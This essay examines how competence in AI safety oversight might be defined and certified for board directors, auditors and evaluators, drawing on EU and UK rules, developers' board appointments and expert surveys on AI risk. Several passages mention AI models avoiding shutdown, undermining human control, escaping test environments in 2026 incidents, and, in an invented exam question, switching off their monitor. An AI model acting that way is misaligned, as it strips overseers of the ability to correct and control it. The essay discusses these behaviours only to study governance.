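Brundage and colleagues don't specify an exam, a pass mark or a minimum number of years' experience. They give more detail on how to catch bad auditors afterwards. They want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's credential. It might inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, and it could measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.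 These checks come closer to testing judgment than anything in the European rules.

The White House accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator but, as Desai complains, doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, wants minimum qualifications for assessors and independent reviews of their work. The companies are due to hire their auditors by the end of December, so each will have to decide for itself within weeks who qualifies.

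A small group of people has shaped several of these definitions. The Code's safety chapter lists nine chairs and vice-chairs of the groups that drafted it, and three of them, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, now sit on the scientific panel. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists seven of the panel's members as authors, including Bengio, Anderljung and Miles Brundage. Such overlap is normal in a young field, but it makes agreement between the documents weaker evidence than if unconnected groups had written them.

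### Britain's plan for a new profession

The UK government is trying to build a profession of AI assurance, made up of people who check that AI systems are trustworthy and work as intended. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the government considered three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. It chose to start with individuals.

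Even so, the UK government thought setting up a regulated body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature". It had similar doubts about certifying processes, because a certificate might suggest that experts agreed on best practice when they did not. The quality of existing certificates was hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service.

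The government also worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to study what AI auditors need to know. Every audit role required knowledge of risks and how to reduce them, regulation, ethics, and particular sectors. Technical roles required a deeper understanding of complex AI systems, while roles that audited a company's governance relied more on soft skills such as leadership and strategy. The governance auditor's role is the closest of these to a director's, because both involve examining how a company makes decisions rather than running technical tests.

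The government announced a consortium to build the profession in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the consortium and lists the first year's tasks in *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. They include a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow the code. The consortium will also consider whether the profession should eventually have certification, registration or both.

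By late September 2026, members were still working on the code and the framework. *One year on* (2026), a notice from the trade association techUK for a conference on the plan, lists the lack of an agreed competency framework and a professional body among the sector's remaining problems. Certification is likely to begin with AI auditors. If the consortium's first year runs from its launch, the skills framework should be ready by about June 2027.

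The framework may be of limited use to a frontier developer's board, because a person could one day be a registered AI assurance professional in Britain while knowing little about catastrophic risk. British assurance firms check many kinds of AI, including systems that screen job applicants or support doctors, and most of their customers have no reason to worry about a model that escapes human control. The government has a separate body, the AI Security Institute, for security risks from the most advanced models.

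### The definitions compared

| Role | Evidence of expertise | Who decides | Test of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team under the EU Code | PhD, publications or equivalent experience; an evaluation method; or three years' relevant work | The developer, subject to review by the AI Office | None |
| Outside evaluator under the EU Code | Significant expertise in the risk, with skill and experience in evaluation | The developer, subject to review by the AI Office | None |
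| Member of the EU's scientific panel | PhD or equivalent, professional experience and proven scientific impact | The European Commission | None mentioned; applicants sent documents |
| Auditor, as proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Basic credential plus specialty endorsements | A new accreditation programme | Not specified at entry; an oversight body would inspect finished audits |
| AI assurance professional in Britain | Not yet settled | Not yet settled; probably the keeper of a register | Not yet settled |
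| Auditor under the White House accord | None stated | The developer | None |

### What carries over to a director

A safety committee candidate who designed a widely used test of models' hacking skills meets the Code's definition of an evaluator for cyber risk and could probably have applied to the scientific panel. A candidate who spent twenty years inspecting nuclear power stations and finding flaws in their operators' safety arguments would have to argue that this experience is "directly transferable", and would have no scientific impact on AI to show the Commission.

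But a director reads evaluations rather than running them. The inspector may be better at finding the weakest assumption in a risk report, and has more practice at resisting pressure from a company that wants to switch something on. The existing definitions would favour the test designer because they are based on the ability to produce evidence rather than the ability to tell when it is inadequate. A research record may or may not show that second ability.

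Still, a directors' standard could tie expertise to a particular risk, as the Code does. "AI safety expert" is too vague to be useful on a board. If a committee described one member as qualified on cyber attacks and another on biological weapons, it would at least know which risks none of its members were qualified to assess.

The Code's idea that expertise can belong to a team also suits a committee, up to a point. Five directors with one specialty each would leave three of the panel's eight areas uncovered and would find it hard to check one another. Evaluators on a team work side by side for weeks and can catch a colleague's mistakes, whereas a committee's only biologist may give a ten-minute opinion that no other member can assess. The two-part credential that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors would therefore be a better model than a collection of specialists. Every director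 would need the same basic competence, and some would add an endorsement.

The basic part would need different contents for directors, who need to know less about audit procedure and more about how a test result can mislead. The Code's requirements for evaluators could supply much of the material. Suppose a summary reports that outside testers spent eight business days on a model with all its safeguards on and found nothing alarming. Even without being able to design the test, a director who knew the Code would notice that the testers had less than half the usual time and never saw what the model could do without its safeguards.

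Brundage and colleagues offer something similar for audit reports, which they think boards should receive in full. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors typically spend a few weeks and largely trust the company's statements, so they can miss abilities that only skilled testers would draw out. At the second, they spend months and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. An examiner could give candidates a reassuring conclusion from a lowest-level audit and ask what it does not rule out.

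A rule that accepts equivalent experience is also worth keeping, since requiring a PhD in AI would exclude the nuclear inspector. But under the Code, the company whose work the evaluator will examine decides what counts as equivalent. A certifier would be a better judge, especially if it published anonymized examples of the experience it had accepted and rejected.

The panel's independence test would not work for directors, because almost all of them would fail it. They receive fees from the developer they oversee, and most have a letter of appointment that amounts to a contract. It would be easier to adapt the rule that Brundage and colleagues suggest for lead auditors, who should hold no shares directly in the company they audit. Even that rule could be difficult for a former head of research to meet, because shares in a private company are often hard to sell quickly.

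Finally, a board could treat missing expertise as a reason for less confidence in the result, as the Code does with a missing evaluator. A committee with no member who understands biology could record that gap in its minutes. Before approving a model with high scores on biology tests, it would ask for a second outside opinion or a wider margin of safety, and state in advance what result would make it refuse.

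## Does a record in AI research or model evaluation show that someone can oversee risk?

The EU's Code of Practice lets companies judge evaluators by their past work. A board that judged candidates for its safety committee mainly by past work would be using something easy to observe, such as publications, as a proxy for competence. Research and evaluation records are probably the best proxies for understanding technical evidence, but they show much less about whether a person can oversee a company.

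### What researchers learn

People who have trained machine learning models know how often a good result turns out to be a mistake, and a director with that experience will ask about training runs that weren't reported. A new method may look better only because its inventors spent more time adjusting it than the old one, or because they reported the best of ten runs.

Researchers are also better at recognising implausible claims. Suppose managers tell the committee that extra training has removed a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen. Researchers know that such training often teaches a model to refuse rather than to forget, and that a little further training can bring the answers back. A director who knew this would ask whether anyone had tried to bring them back, and would worry more about theft of the model's weights, because a thief could do the further training.

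Some people go further and argue that directors without this background cannot question managers at all. A layperson can read out a good question but may not know whether the reply answers it. For example, a director might ask why a model's hacking score has doubled in a month, and the head of evaluations might reply that the model hasn't changed but the testers have given it better tools. A layperson might find that reassuring, but attackers could give the model the same tools, so last month's score understated the model's hacking ability.

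This argument is too strong for individual directors. A director can ask who chose the tests or whose bonus depends on the launch without understanding machine learning, and can take a confusing answer to an adviser. The argument is much more convincing for a committee as a whole. If no member can follow up on a technical answer during the meeting, managers can end any line of questioning with a reply that nobody understands.

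### What evaluators learn

Evaluation work teaches people how a test can understate what a model can do. Suppose a model solves 10 of 50 hacking tasks, and the board's summary reports a 20% success rate. An experienced evaluator reads the logs and finds that the test software crashed during 15 tasks and that the model refused to attempt another 12. Only the remaining 23 tasks tested the model's ability, and it solved 43% of them. That figure may be too high if the other 27 tasks were harder, but the board should see both figures.

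Evaluators who have cleared a model and then seen another team get a dangerous answer from it are likely to be cautious about the next clean result. Publishing research doesn't necessarily teach this caution, because a researcher can write many papers about new methods without ever having to certify that a danger is absent.

The length of an evaluator's record is a poor guide to its quality, since someone may have run thirty weak tests. A board could ask candidates to describe one of their own tests that missed something, how they found out and what they changed. Evaluators also normally hand over their results and leave the decision to someone else, so they may have had no practice in deciding whether the evidence justifies a release.

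### What AI experts know about safety

A good record in machine learning does not guarantee even basic knowledge of AI safety. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

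They rated their familiarity with eight concepts, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Four came from AI safety, and the broadest was the alignment problem. The other three were more specific. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals may pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

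| Concept | Had at most heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Only 2% were as unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. But more than 40% were as unfamiliar with each of the two hardest machine learning terms, so the gaps extended beyond safety. The safety researchers, by contrast, knew somewhat less about machine learning than the others did.

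People who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. That correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

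Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Respondents' opinions barely changed after they read a short text, in most cases a warning about AI or other technologies. This counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments, although five minutes of reading is a weak test. 77% of respondents thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people who didn't know the terms took the danger seriously.

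The figures for safety researchers are especially uncertain because the study included at most about ten, most of them from a single fellowship programme that also funded the study. Respondents rated their own familiarity, and nobody checked whether they could explain the concepts. Familiarity has probably grown since then, as developers have disclosed incidents involving their own models. Even so, a board shouldn't assume that a candidate with fifty machine learning papers has thought about how a model might resist control.

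### What citations and prizes measure

A citation count is the number of times later papers refer to a person's work. It is a fair measure of how much other researchers have used that work, but it also depends on how many people publish in the same area. A paper on image recognition has far more potential readers than one on protecting model weights. The count also includes citations from papers that criticise the work. Someone who secures a developer's computers, or secretly tests models for a government, may have no citations.

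Prizes are limited in a different way because they reward a person's best work. John Hennessy, who became chair of Google's parent company in 2018, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on processor design. The prize is strong evidence of technical ability but not of any particular knowledge of dangerous models. Scientists whose first nine ideas fail can still have a great career if the tenth transforms their field, but directors who stop nine dangerous releases could still allow a catastrophe by approving a tenth.

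Building AI systems also gives people little practice in judging institutions and incentives. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. The company had the technical knowledge it needed, but its decision process let managers set that knowledge aside. A safety director has to notice similar failures, such as when an evaluator's warning in the first draft of a report is missing from the second.

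Some researchers are good at overseeing risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, whose career was not in rocketry, served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. Partly by talking to the people who did the work, he learned that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it closer to 1 in 100,000. A scientist's habit of asking where a number came from can be useful outside the laboratory, but a list of publications doesn't show who will question their own colleagues in this way.

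Expertise in disasters may not help someone see one coming. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the trouble with risky mortgages seemed "likely to be contained". The worst financial crisis in decades followed. Bernanke's research on banks and financial crises later won him a Nobel prize in economics, and his knowledge of the Great Depression probably improved his response once the crisis had started. A single case can't prove much, but it suggests that a board should distinguish between directors who can handle a crisis and those who can recognise one early.

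### Whom developers have chosen

In July 2026, Bernanke joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its board. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees and one vacancy. The board also had a vacancy in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026).

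OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, among the members (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September, and it gained the power to delay launches (Fortune, 2024). Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, bringing it to five members. Google, Meta and SpaceX do not appear to have named the members of an equivalent committee.

The table's last column gives the company's main reasons for choosing each person or, for founders and longer-serving members, how they got the seat.

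| Body | Member | Background | Reason or route |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI committee | Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor of machine learning | Research on AI safety and robustness |
| OpenAI committee | Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher; adviser at a US agency that evaluates models | Research and evaluation experience |
| OpenAI committee | Paul Nakasone | Retired general; led the National Security Agency | Cybersecurity |
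| OpenAI committee | Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Member since the committee began |
| OpenAI committee | Nicole Seligman | Lawyer; former Sony executive | Member since the committee began |
| Anthropic board | Dario Amodei | AI researcher; Anthropic's chief executive | Founder; elected by common shareholders |
| Anthropic board | Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president | Founder; elected by common shareholders |
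| Anthropic board | Yasmin Razavi | Investor at Spark Capital | Elected by preferred shareholders |
| Anthropic board | Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Leadership and philanthropy |
| Anthropic board | Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and White House official | Technology, public service and governance |
| Anthropic board | Vas Narasimhan | Physician; chief executive of Novartis | Bringing medicines through regulation |
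| Anthropic trust | Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of a global health charity | One of the first trustees |
| Anthropic trust | Richard Fontaine | Head of a security think tank | National security |
| Anthropic trust | Ben Bernanke | Economist; former central banker | Leadership in the financial crisis |
| Anthropic trust | Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist | Scientific rigour and leading large projects |

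Only three of these fifteen people, Kolter, Christiano and Dario Amodei, have made their careers in AI research. Amodei is also Anthropic's chief executive, whom the rest of its board is supposed to oversee. If another director doubted his account of a technical result, the board would have no other member with a comparable research record to give an independent view.

OpenAI used research records more directly. OpenAI (2024) presented Kolter's appointment as a way to strengthen its governance with expertise in AI safety and alignment. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, said Christiano had worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government and had been an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. Both men sit on the nonprofit's board and are only non-voting observers on the company's board, but their committee can still halt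 a release.

The committee's work is also broader than either man's research. Kolter told the Associated Press that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", in an interview carried by Fortune (2025). The article gives the example of a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. A professor of machine learning could explain how training makes a chatbot flatter its users, but would need a psychiatrist's help to judge how that affects someone with a mental illness.

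Anthropic has chosen trustees mostly for experience outside AI research and model evaluation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees clearly cover the last three. None has made a career in AI safety, although Stubbs has written about whether other scientists can reproduce research done with AI. Christiano, a trustee until April 2024, did have that expertise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, "not an AI safety body".

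In the trust's defence, trustees mainly choose directors, which requires different skills from reading an evaluation. But they also advise Anthropic on AI's risks, and people with no safety background may struggle to recognise which board candidates have one.

Narasimhan's experience may be more relevant than it looks. Anthropic points out that he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. A drug company has to weigh the risk of rare side effects against the value of a launch, which is similar to what a safety committee does. However, a regulator, not the company, decides whether to approve a medicine, and the methods for testing medicines are much more settled than those for testing AI models.

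Anthropic also praises appointees' judgment in its announcements. The one about Bernanke quotes Shah saying that the standard for trustees is "expertise, independence, and sound judgment". Anthropic reports that Daniela Amodei used similar words about Liddell. Companies write such announcements to present their choices favorably, and these cite distinguished careers rather than particular decisions. An outsider therefore can't tell whether anyone tested the appointees' judgment or inferred it from their reputations.

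### Ties to developers

The people with the best technical records often have the closest ties to the companies they would oversee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a method for training models on people's ratings of their answers. If that method caused a problem, he would have to judge the effects of his own work as a director. His public statements suggest he is willing to do so. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warns that training agents to earn as much reward as possible could lead them to undermine human control. He adds that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

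He still advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he takes no part there in anything to do with OpenAI or in evaluating any company's models. The rule is sensible, but the government loses an experienced evaluator's help with evaluations. Because the field is so small, a board that recruits an expert often weakens some other check on developers.

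The prospect of a job at the company can also affect the independence of trustees and directors, because those who hope to join management have a reason not to annoy it. Kahn reports that in August 2026 the judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left Anthropic's trust to become the company's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of this job influenced his work as a trustee. A waiting period of a year or two between such roles would reduce the temptation to please management.

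Evaluators who want a developer to rehire them face a similar temptation. They can accept a shorter test than they wanted, or describe a worrying result in mild language, without falsifying anything. An evaluator could therefore have a long list of clients because they caused those clients little trouble.

University researchers may also depend on developers for grants, early access to models and jobs for their students. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave a board with very few candidates who understand the technology. The board could instead ask candidates to name the funder of each major piece of work and to say whether they have ever published a result that the funder disliked.

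### Counting experts from their biographies

Investors comparing many boards can't interview every director, so some use published biographies. MSCI, a company that compiles share indices, used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to analyze the biographies of 24,035 directors who were on the boards of large companies around the world in March 2024. The model sorted their expertise into three types. "Direct" expertise covered AI development, such as a career in machine learning. "Transferable" expertise included mathematics and data science, and "ancillary" expertise covered AI's risks and consequences, including in fields such as data privacy and intellectual property law.

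GPT-4 estimated that 2.4% of the directors had direct expertise and that one board in five had such a director. It found financial expertise on 97% of boards.

Even a small error rate matters when so few people have the label. The 2.4% amounts to about 577 people. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of non-experts as experts, about 235 of those 577, or two in five, would not be experts. The model could also have missed real experts whose biographies left out an old research job. Checking a few hundred biographies by hand would show how serious either error was.

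Even accurate labels would be a poor guide to AI safety competence. An engineer who built a model to choose advertisements would have direct expertise, and a lawyer specialising in data privacy would have ancillary expertise, but a veteran nuclear inspector might get no label. None of the examples for the three types of expertise concerns catastrophic risk, so a frontier developer could fill its board with "AI experts", none of whom had thought about a model escaping control.

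Biographies also list jobs rather than what people did in them. "Led a safety team for four years" could describe someone who approved every release or someone who stopped two. A developer could publish more useful information about each committee member, such as a flawed safety claim they exposed, the evidence they used and whether their employer acted on it. Much of that would be confidential. Candidates would also choose flattering examples, so someone would need to check their accounts with former colleagues, including some who had disagreed with them.

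## Can a competence standard be neutral when experts disagree about AI risk?

Anyone who writes an exam for safety directors, or rates their past decisions, has to decide what counts as good judgment about AI risk. AI researchers disagree so much about the size of that risk that almost any answer key will look wrong to some of them. A certifier therefore needs to know how wide the disagreement is, what causes it, and which exam questions would be fair to every side.

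### How far apart the estimates are

Researchers disagree even about the next fifteen years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. In April and May 2026, these experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, a 24% chance that it would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. That leaves about 30% for smaller effects. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported another survey, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Those researchers may still disagree about the size of the risk, since someone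 who thinks a disaster has a 2% chance may want to slow down as much as someone who thinks it has a 50% chance.

The best-known figures on extinction come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Of those researchers, 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%. But the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), and some very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. An examiner could truthfully tell candidates that researchers put the risk at 5% or at 16%, but the two figures would give different impressions.

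The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Other opinions changed a good deal. The share of respondents who wanted safety research given higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the question.

In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, rather than asking for probabilities (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3.4% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use and 8.8% misinformation. Smaller groups named alignment and control, advanced AI, safety or disempowerment. These smaller groups and those who named existential risk add up to 12% at most.

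These results are compatible with the 2023 survey because the two surveys measure different things. A researcher may think there is a 5% chance of extinction in the distant future and still worry more about fake news at the next election. A certifier could cite either survey to claim that the field agrees with it.

### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked about extinction-level outcomes in four ways. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes a probability of at least 10%. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* thought the wording pushed people towards alarming answers. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that answers to the four questions were similar, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the fourth.

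That is a fair reply about those four questions, but all of them asked for a probability without giving examples of other small risks. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some rare events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody should treat 5% as a measurement.

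Even professionals can misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute originally presented one result as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question was what share of the panel would later say that events best matched the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. Most of the superforecasters in the table below, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave answers more than a hundred times lower.

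| Who answered | Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 15 specialists in existential risk in the same study | Extinction by 2100 | Median 4.75% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | Extinction or similar, at any time | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
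| 241 language models, November 2026 | Extinction or similar, at any time | Median 10%, mean 10.2% |

The last row shows why a certifier should be wary of having an AI model draft the answer key. Kauk put the 2023 question to the models and found that the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Their estimates probably reflect what people have written, including these surveys. Kauk points out that the models may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

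### What the main camps believe

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, expects severe danger soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues attribute most of this speed-up to AI itself. They argue that companies are not on track to make such a system share human goals, and that using a misaligned system to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They therefore want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international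 agreement.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work to arrive in 2050, if it arrives this century. That is more than twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's date, even though the milestone is easier. Some panellists may have changed their minds since the spring.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, set out a rival position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that after a capability is invented, companies still have to build products with it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. This takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which they think gives society time to adapt and keep control. They regard catastrophe from misaligned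 superintelligence as speculative, and think drastic measures against it could make things worse by concentrating power. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm, for example by strengthening the defences of systems that attackers would target.

A third camp objects to the attention given to extinction. When thousands of people signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that AI was already causing harm, including worker exploitation, data taken without consent, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They argued that talk of a future superintelligence lets those companies avoid responsibility for what they do now. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly want policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

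A person can belong to more than one of these camps, for example by expecting powerful AI in 2027 and also thinking that the people whom AI already harms deserve more attention. But each camp would write a different syllabus for directors.

### Twenty-two people who tried to agree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether informed people could settle some of their disagreements about AI risk through discussion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. Those concerned about AI risk were specialists, while the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours reading, forecasting and discussing.

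At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Each could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously. Even so, the participants' forecasts implied that resolving one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

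Most of the gap came from different expectations about the longer term. The groups disagreed about when AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, so a claim of rapid extinction needs extraordinary evidence. The concerned group reasoned that one should expect danger because more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

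The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, highlights the sceptics' long-run worry as a surprising result.

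Twenty-two people chosen for their strong views cannot represent a field, and their discussions took place before the incidents of 2026, in which models got out of test environments. Getting out is a smaller feat than copying oneself and resisting shutdown, but the incidents are closer to a demonstration of those abilities than anything the sceptics had seen in 2023. A new round might find a narrower gap. The lasting lesson for a certifier is that two people can fully understand each other, study the same material for weeks and still give estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

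### How an exam can favour one side

The choice of topics is the most visible source of bias. Gebru and Bender would probably find an exam lopsided if it had ten questions on loss of control and none on discrimination. A certifier can reply that the exam covers only severe risks and that other experts should examine the rest. People who think catastrophe is unlikely could accept this, much as a fire inspector can check a building's exits without expecting a fire. They would still object if the syllabus treated catastrophe as certain.

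A threshold for acceptable risk is harder to defend. Suppose two candidates agree that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, an expected loss of 100 lives, and that the model will speed up medical research enough to save about 300 lives. One approves the release because it saves more lives on average. The other refuses because he believes no company has the right to impose that risk on people who never agreed to it. No further fact about AI would settle their disagreement, so examiners who accept only one answer are choosing between ethical theories.

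The burden of proof also matters, because much of the evidence that reaches a board is ambiguous. Ambiguous results delay a model's release if managers must show that it is safe, but allow the release if objectors must show that it is dangerous. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration would probably choose opposite rules. A certifier could avoid choosing by asking candidates to apply a rule the company has already accepted, such as its own safety policy or the EU's Code of Practice. But a good director should sometimes notice that the rule itself is inadequate.

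### One question, written two ways

Here is an invented question that favours people who expect severe risk:

> In 3 of 200 test runs, a new model tried to switch off the program that monitors it. Explain why the board should refuse to release the model.

The answer key gives full marks to candidates who call this an early sign of loss of control and say it will get worse as models improve. A candidate who suspects that a badly written test caused the behavior can only lose marks. Asking candidates to explain why such a rare glitch should not delay a useful product would be just as partisan in the other direction.

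A more neutral version gives the same result and lets candidates reach their own decision:

> In 3 of 200 test runs, a new model tried to switch off the program that monitors it. Company policy forbids release if this would happen in more than 1% of runs. The head of alignment thinks the model is resisting oversight. The head of product thinks the test's instructions confused it. (a) Do the results show that the model breaks the policy? (b) What finding would count against each explanation? (c) Would you approve, delay or refuse the release, and what would change your mind?

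The right answer to part (a) is that the results do not show whether the model meets the 1% limit. It failed in 1.5% of runs, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 4.3%. In part (b), a candidate might suggest rewriting the instructions and running the test again. If the behaviour disappeared, that would be evidence against resistance, and if it continued, that would be evidence against confusion. In part (c), any of the three decisions can earn full marks if it fits the candidate's earlier answers and names evidence the company could collect.

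The second version is fairer but not perfectly neutral. Someone chose to ask about a model that interferes with its monitor instead of one that rejects qualified job applicants. The 1% limit is also a judgment, and a candidate may think it far too high. Markers should give credit to a candidate who says so.

### Four remedies and their costs

A standard could require candidates to describe a view they reject in terms its supporters accept. The economist Bryan Caplan called a similar exercise the "ideological Turing test". A candidate who expects disaster might write the case for treating AI as normal technology, and supporters of that view would mark it. The test would catch people who know their opponents only as caricatures, who are dangerous on a committee because they stop listening. But the adversarial collaboration showed that people can pass this kind of test and still disagree as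 much as before. The test therefore measures understanding but is weak evidence of whether a candidate will decide well. Candidates would have to take it aloud or under supervision to rule out help from an AI model.

Marking candidates' reasoning instead of their conclusions would help when they start from different beliefs. Suppose two candidates begin with the two groups' estimates, 20% and 0.12%, and then learn something five times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. The first should move to about 56% and the second to about 0.6%. If they do, both have reasoned correctly and deserve the same marks, even though one now thinks catastrophe more likely than not and the other still thinks it very unlikely. The drawback is that the exam cannot fail someone who reasons impeccably from a foolish starting point. A committee needs good decisions, and an exam that ignores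 conclusions entirely does not test for them.

Examiners from several camps could spot loaded questions that examiners from a single camp would miss. But someone would have to decide how many seats each camp gets, and the surveys support different splits. On a panel of nine, people concerned about loss of control or extinction would get about one seat if seats were allotted by researchers' greatest worry, but three to five if they were allotted by the share of researchers who see at least a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome.

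Mixed panels are also slow. If each of three camps could veto any question, and each independently rejected 30% of them, only about a third would survive (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). An exam of 100 questions would need nearly 300 drafts, and the questions left might be the dullest. Examiners can't count on changing one another's minds, but they only need to agree on what a good answer looks like. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

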